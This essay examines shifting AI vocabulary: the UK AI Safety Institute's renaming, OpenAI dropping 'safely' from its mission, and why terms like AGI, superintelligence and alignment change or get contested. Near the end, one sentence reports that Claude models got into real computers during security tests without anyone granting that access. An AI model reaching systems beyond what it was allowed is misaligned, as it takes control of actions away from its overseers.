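### From "safety" to "security"

Organisations can also change which harms they set out to prevent. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team that worked with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

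In the same announcement, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But eWeek points out that when the government launched the institute in November 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. Both accounts could be true if the institute had done little work on bias. In that case, the change affected the institute's responsibilities more than its staff's daily work.

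"Security" usually implies an adversary, such as a criminal who tampers with a hospital AI. If the AI misreads scans because of poor training data, that is a safety problem. After the renaming, the institute still covered loss of control, even though it needs no human attacker. Ten days after the change, the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and in July the institute launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. But an AI that unfairly rejects women's job applications, which fell within the 2023 goal, was outside the new focus.

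The AI Now Institute, which criticised the renaming, was more concerned about the renamed institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that vulnerabilities in these systems could threaten national security. If that reading is right, the renamed institute changed its relationship to the military as well as its list of harms. In its announcement, the government mentioned only assessing the risks of frontier AI with the laboratory.

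### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

As reported, OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission stated in its tax filings. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) gives the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The next filing, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Sam Altman signed in November 2025, gives it as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

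Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, went through the filings year by year and found that OpenAI added "safely" only in the one for 2022. Earlier filings mentioned "safe AI technology" instead. The filing for 2024 dropped both. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every filing before the one for 2024 had included "safely", but the wordings listed in the same article contradict this.

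The shorter sentence was already in OpenAI's 2018 charter, followed by a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", although OpenAI (2024) dates the rephrasing to 2019. For several years the company gave one mission in public and another to the tax authorities, until its filing for 2024 used the shorter sentence too. That filing also dropped the words about financial return, just after OpenAI had restructured its business so that investors could hold ordinary shares.

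Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, reads it as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. The age of the sentence counts against this reading, as does another part of the same filing, which describes the year's work and still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity". OpenAI also still says that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control".

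Ebrahim also argues that OpenAI's boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. This is a better argument, because the tax authorities can compare a charity's conduct with its stated mission, as Willison notes. But the word "safely" gave the authorities little to enforce, since the filing didn't specify which harms counted or how much risk of them was acceptable. The terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 are more specific, and allow a safety committee of the foundation's board to halt the release of a model.

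## Why the field keeps coining terms, and whether to keep the old ones

When AI vocabulary changes, as when OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission, people often guess at the motives. The usual explanations are progress, overuse, money, embarrassment and confusion. Several can be true of the same word, but they predict different things, so we can check how well each fits a particular change.

### Too close to the cloud

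Helen Toner thinks the term "AGI" was clear enough when the technology was far off but is now too vague, much as "London" is enough of a destination for a flight from Chicago but not for a taxi from Heathrow. In a 2026 essay she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, such as matching people at most mental tasks, learning as efficiently as they do, or doing their paid work. While all AI was narrow, people could use the term without specifying which idea they meant and still be understood. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

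Toner's explanation depends on AI's uneven progress, which lets a system meet one definition long before another. If she is right, a word will work until machines come close to what it describes, and people will then start naming the parts separately. Terms such as "Recursive AI" and "self-sufficient AI" fit this prediction, and so does the disagreement over whether AGI exists yet. In April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, serious people announced that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away.

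However, people disagreed about the underlying ideas long before machines came close. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Toner can reply that these differences had few practical consequences at the time. She thinks "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most ways.

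### Words that wear out

When a technical term catches on, people start using it without learning what it originally meant. Nate Soares has made this complaint about "alignment", and Ajeya Cotra makes it about "AGI" in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. She was on a panel whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, but eight said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years, so at least five must have given both answers.

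Those answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine that could do every job might go unused for years while employers adapted. But instead of arguing this when Cotra pressed them, the panellists asked what AGI really meant and said we more or less had it already. Cotra worries that people who think AGI has arrived but see little change around them will conclude that it doesn't matter much.

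If this explanation is right, a term's meaning should weaken as its use spreads, and specialists should switch to a new one. But popularity can't weaken a term by itself. People must also be able to stretch its meaning without being corrected. Millions of people use "kilogram" without weakening its meaning, because anyone who misuses it can be corrected with a shop's scales.

### Choosing the word and the date

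A company that defines AGI has a large say in when AGI is considered to have arrived, and Aguilera Briones points out that the date can move share prices and trigger or delay regulation. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, which makes each definition hard to separate from what the company's best model can do. One example it gives is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who has speculated that some current models are already a kind of AGI and compares Claude's coding to that of the company's top engineers.

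Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil in 2025 that there are "enormous incentives" to declare some near-future system an AGI. Company leaders have promised AGI within a few years, part of their companies' value may rest on those promises, and a reputation for being ahead attracts customers and staff. The AI Now Institute says AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". By its account, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, dismissed AI's climate impact by arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change anyway and that AGI is the best hope.

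Some behaviour fits this explanation closely. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes Huang's first announcement, in March 2026. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Huang said that AGI by this test was already here, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. Later in the interview he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". OpenAI's staff also seem to have thought about when the company could declare AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Wired report that they debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress would make it harder to do so.

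But companies can also gain by avoiding the term "AGI." When Sam Altman called it "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025, Max Tegmark told Goldman that Altman was trying to escape regulation, and compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it's unclear whether cocaine is a drug. If a company can benefit from both claiming and disclaiming AGI, self-interest can explain anything it does. To test that explanation, one has to name a particular gain at a particular time.

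The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft offers such a test. While it was in force, OpenAI could start ending Microsoft's exclusive rights by declaring AGI, yet Altman played down the term in the summer of 2025. Greg Brockman didn't welcome journalists to "the AGI era" until September 2026, about four months after the clause had gone. This timing doesn't fit the most obvious financial motive, though OpenAI may have feared a fight with its biggest backer.

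### Embarrassing company

People also drop words because of who else uses them. Dario Amodei prefers "powerful AI" partly because "AGI" reminds him of science fiction. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge asserts that the heads of the big technology companies have always disliked that association. *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword* compares "AGI" to teenage slang that lost its appeal once grandparents started asking about it.

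If this explanation is right, the new word should sound more sober than the old one. "Powerful AI" and "high-level machine intelligence" do, but "superintelligence" doesn't. Chief executives now say they are building superintelligence, though Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, says in *Are you feeling it?* that she had thought of it as something "you definitely shouldn't mention" in public if you wanted to be taken seriously.

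The field's own name is another exception. According to The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026), the computer scientist John McCarthy came up with the more exciting name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s after his first choice, "automata studies", had failed. Associations clearly influence what people call things, but some people want the glamour that others find embarrassing.

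### Talking past each other

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that much of the confusion about whether AGI has arrived, or ever could, comes from people using different definitions without saying so. The paper also introduces its own term for a stage between narrow and general AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think many people also confuse capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is what its surroundings let it do. In Amodei's description of powerful AI, writing a very good novel is a capability. Ordering materials and giving people directions also take power, because somebody has to give the system access to suppliers and staff.

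If confusion were the main cause, disputes should fade once people look at the same evidence and state their definitions. Both sides of the quarrel over GPT-6 Astra had much the same test scores and still disagreed, so shared evidence isn't enough. But few of them had stated a definition, so the quarrel doesn't show whether doing that would have helped. Confusion also explains quarrels over old terms better than it explains new terms, because people who coin a term have often noticed a distinction that others missed.

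### Three changes of vocabulary

**"Transformative AI"** dates from 2016, when no system was close to AGI. Toner's explanation still fits in a modified form. Holden Karnofsky saw in advance that AI might change the world without having a person's range of abilities, so he named the effect separately. Money explains little here, because he worked for a grant-making organisation with no AI to sell. He may also have wanted a more neutral term, but his stated reason is enough to explain the choice.

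**The move from "AGI" to "superintelligence"** has several causes. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Around the same time, according to Kahn, Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term". Siegler links the switch to Altman's public friction with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had dismissed claims of reaching AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". By November 2025, Fortune (2025) was describing Microsoft as the latest company to rebrand its work as a drive towards superintelligence, and called this "better marketing than science". In *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), the data scientist David Bader similarly attributes the rush to "competitive positioning".

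Foundation Capital's *Narrative power in the AI era* gives a more flattering explanation, that the industry has passed AGI and set itself a harder goal. But Altman had claimed only to know how to build AGI, and a venture capital firm benefits when people believe that AI is ahead of schedule. Goldman suggests that disappointment with GPT-5, released in August 2025, made executives wary of the word "AGI". That may explain why others dropped it that month, but Altman had switched terms seven months earlier.

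Speakers also sometimes change the term simply because they are talking about something different. When OpenAI set up its superalignment team in 2023, it chose "superintelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability. Marketing better explains the labels of 2025, when Meta and Microsoft each added an adjective to "superintelligence" within a few months of each other.

**"Alignment"** has stayed in use and gained new meanings. Paul Christiano first used "the alignment problem" for building AI that shares human values. In 2026 Anthropic published an "alignment assessment" of cybersecurity incidents, another paper described an "economic alignment problem", and Aguilera Briones deliberately borrowed the word for getting people to agree on what "AGI" means. We would expect this if terms lose precision as they become popular, but that isn't the full explanation, because Christiano narrowed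 his own definition in 2018, when the word was already spreading.

The wider use may also suit companies, because they can then count a polite and obedient chatbot as progress on a problem that once concerned machines far beyond human control. There is little direct evidence that anyone widened the word for that purpose, and researchers who expect lessons from today's models to carry over to stronger ones would use it the same way.

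The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Explanation | "Transformative AI" | "AGI" to "superintelligence" | Wider use of "alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress separated the meanings | Good fit, but in anticipation | Partial | Partial |
| Success wore the word out | Weak | Partial | Good |
| Companies gain | Weak | Good, especially for 2025 | Possible |
| Distance from associations | Possible | Poor | Poor, since the word stayed |
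| Confusion | Poor | Partial | Partial |

### Ban the word and see what is left

A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The philosopher William James answered that it depends on what you mean by "go round". The man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in that sense he does. But he is never behind it, so in another sense he doesn't. Once people separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

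In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers turns this into a method. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about the world, and if they can't, it was almost certainly about the word alone. The exceptions are a few very basic terms, perhaps including "good", for which the language has no substitute.

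The second step requires the new disagreement to be part of the old one. As a rough guide, it is part of the old one only if settling it either way would settle the old one too. For example, if two people arguing over whether a suspect is a murderer disagree about whether he held the knife, answering that question could settle their argument. But there may be no such question left for people who know the same facts about Pluto's size and orbit and still argue over whether it is a planet.

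People disagreed about whether OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, was AGI. It had learned to search the web and use software tools while it reasoned. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI and that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in the workplace, called it a "jagged" AGI. Others thought it was a marginal improvement.

Suppose Ann says o3 is AGI and Ben says it isn't. When they have to describe o3 without the terms "AGI", "general intelligence" and "human-level", they agree that it can compare products by reading reviews and working out which features matter, and that it can't learn a skill from experience unless somebody retrains it. Their real disagreement is that Ann thinks o3 could hold down most office jobs and Ben doesn't.

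Whether this makes their original dispute substantive depends on why Ann calls o3 AGI. If her reason is simply that it can attempt almost any kind of question, she would still call it AGI even if Ben convinced her that it would fail at every office job. Their dispute over "AGI" is then verbal, and their disagreement about jobs is important but separate. If her reason is that she expects it to do those jobs, they were arguing about jobs all along, and an employer could help settle the matter with a trial.

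Whether "is o3 AGI?" is a verbal question has no general answer, because Chalmers insists that it depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on. The quarrel over a Microsoft paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 looks mostly verbal, since Aguilera Briones reports that people largely agreed about what the model did. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people who disagreed about o3 had different kinds of work in mind, in which case a programmer and a travel agent could both be right about their own fields.

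The method can also expose false agreement. Cotra's panellists raised their hands for the same sentence about AGI, but a question about jobs, which didn't contain the word, showed that they might have meant different things by it.

A verbal dispute can still matter. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) describes the usual view that people should end a dispute that is merely verbal. Chalmers makes exceptions for laws, contracts and words with strong associations, such as "torture". OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft fell under the exception for contracts.

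Where nothing like that is at stake, Chalmers would replace "What is X?" with a question about what role people want X to play. People have wanted "AGI" to mark the point when machines can take most jobs, the point when AI starts to improve itself, and the point when a research field has reached its final goal. Different systems could reach these points years apart.

### A championship without a scoreboard

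People keep arguing about some words even after they have separated the senses, though Chalmers's method suggests they should lose interest. W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, noticed this with "art", "democracy" and "social justice". Each side knows that others use the word differently, but still thinks its own use is the right one and can defend it with respectable arguments.

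Gallie imagines a sport, something like skittles, with no points or judges. The champions are the team that plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, and others for swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their own side "the champions" and try to win over everyone else. No rule can settle which team plays best, but the supporters' disagreement is real because they are all judging the same game.

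To be essentially contested in Gallie's sense, a concept has to meet seven conditions:

1. It credits somebody or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank the parts differently.
4. New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use and has some grasp of their reasons.
6. All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
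7. Their rivalry plausibly helps to keep up or improve the original achievement.

The last two conditions separate contested concepts from muddled ones, in which people use one word for two unrelated things. *When I say … essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) applies the idea to medical education, where people argue passionately about "competence" and "professionalism" and rarely agree.

"AGI" easily meets the middle conditions. General intelligence has many parts, and the rival definitions, like the bowling teams, each put a different one first. François Chollet's definition prioritizes learning, the psychometric one prioritizes breadth, and OpenAI's charter prioritizes paid work. Aguilera Briones thinks the term has several of the features Gallie described but doesn't decide whether its users share an original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and Hendrycks and colleagues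 call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence". But Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention people, so not everyone starts from that example.

The first condition fits less well than it seems to, because OpenAI treats AGI as an achievement while people who want to ban it see a threat. The seventh is also uncertain, because rival definitions have produced tests that expose different weaknesses, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories, but have also given companies more scores to advertise.

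If "AGI" is even partly contested in Gallie's sense, better measurements won't settle what deserves the name. Chalmers can accept this, because people who stop using the word may still disagree about which abilities matter most, which is a real disagreement about values. They would argue more clearly if they stopped presenting it as a disagreement about whether a machine has reached a threshold.

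### Measure it, split it up or let it go

One option is to give AGI a measurable definition. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote one because ambiguity "fuels unproductive debates" and obscures how far today's AI is from AGI. Majumdar objects that "human-level" is a sociological comparison rather than a scientific property, because there is no agreed way to add up people's abilities. Fourati showed how much the partial scores depend on the choice of average.

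People who help write a definition may not stick to it. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, complains that the AI critic Gary Marcus helped develop the psychometric definition and then argued from a different list of ten requirements, some of which sound more like superintelligence. Forrester published its own criteria in August 2025 and now says that AGI is here. Writing criteria down in advance is good practice, but two groups that do so can still reach opposite conclusions.

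Narayanan and Kapoor think every kind of definition has a serious flaw. A definition based on AI's effects depends on the world as well as the machine. One based on a system's inner workings is hard to check, and one based on test scores encourages companies to build for the test. These are good reasons to doubt that any definition captures everything people want from "AGI". They matter less for a contract or a law, which needs a rule people can apply, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

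Toner suggests that people **name specific milestones**, saying which change they expect and why. Her examples are fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion; AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses; AI that no longer needs people to keep it running; and AI that is conscious or has some other claim to moral concern. She suggests even more vivid markers for people who expect a radically different world, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

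Some of these milestones are as vague as AGI. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and people would disagree about whether a laboratory that automated 95% of its research had "fully" automated it. Precision can also make irrelevant details matter. If a forecaster asks when AI will be able to replace people in 99% of today's remote jobs, the answer might depend on a few jobs that the law reserves for humans, which have little to do with why anyone was worried. Even so, a listener can work out from "fully automated AI research" what to look for and what might follow from it, which they can't do from "AGI".

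Narayanan and Kapoor argue against treating AGI as a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed the world at once. They expect neither of AGI, because no particular level of ability stands out, and electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread through the economy. People care about AGI because of its effects, which depend on what society does with it, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we could recognise an AGI only in retrospect. A company's announcement that it had built one would therefore have no consequences for businesses or governments.

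That last claim was too strong when they made it, because in 2025 an announcement from OpenAI could have had consequences for Microsoft. Whether change will be slow is a bigger question. Cotra describes two camps that rely on different periods of history. One points to about 150 years of roughly 2% annual growth in the richest economies, which neither electricity nor the computer visibly raised. The other points to the past 10,000 years, when growth sped up from perhaps 0.1% a year as more people produced more ideas and more food, which supported still more people. The second camp sees no reason for growth to stay at 2% if AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots. Forecasts of AI's peak effect range from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to more than 1,000%.

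Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong about self-improving AI and want early warning of it. But they point out that a system could be an AGI without being close to improving itself, or close to improving itself without being an AGI. That point holds even if change turns out to be fast. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is a possible warning sign that didn't require a definition of AGI.

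Their distinction between capability and power is less comforting than they suggest. They argue that people can choose to keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes. When Claude models got into real computers during security tests, a faulty set-up was partly the cause. That supports the view that an AI's surroundings matter, but nobody had chosen to give the models that access.

**Stop treating AGI as the field's goal.** Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

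- **Illusion of consensus:** a shared word hides disagreement about goals.
- **Supercharging bad science:** vague aims lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
- **Goal lottery:** a goal wins through luck or incentives instead of merit.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
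- **Normalized exclusion:** the people affected, and experts from other fields, have no part in choosing the goals.

They want researchers to set many specific goals and to involve more people in choosing them. They admit they can't rule out a better definition that avoids the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding at least the first. But they note that people often favour AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think people attach so many hopes and fears to the word that even a careful definition won't prevent hype.

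They propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" as the field's goal if it must have a single one. That phrase is at least as open to dispute as "AGI", since "beneficial AI" is also hard to define. Its advantage is that researchers can ask patients or users whether a tool has helped them.

Changing what academics aim for also wouldn't change what companies build. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some companies are explicitly trying to make systems smarter than any human, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous". If critics dropped the word while companies kept trying to build such systems, outsiders would find it harder to discuss that work.

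**A vague word can still be useful as a rough pointer.** Toner would retire "AGI" but keep "superintelligence" for now, even though it is vague, because today's AI is still far enough from it for the word to indicate a direction, as "AGI" did twenty years ago.

One of Toner's readers replied that "superintelligence" was already attracting misleading definitions. Trump's order supports this, since it applies the term even to spam filters. Toner expects a word to fail when machines get close to what it describes, but "superintelligence" began to fail earlier because powerful people liked how it sounded. Her plainest alternative, "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", may last longer because it is too clumsy to make a good brand.
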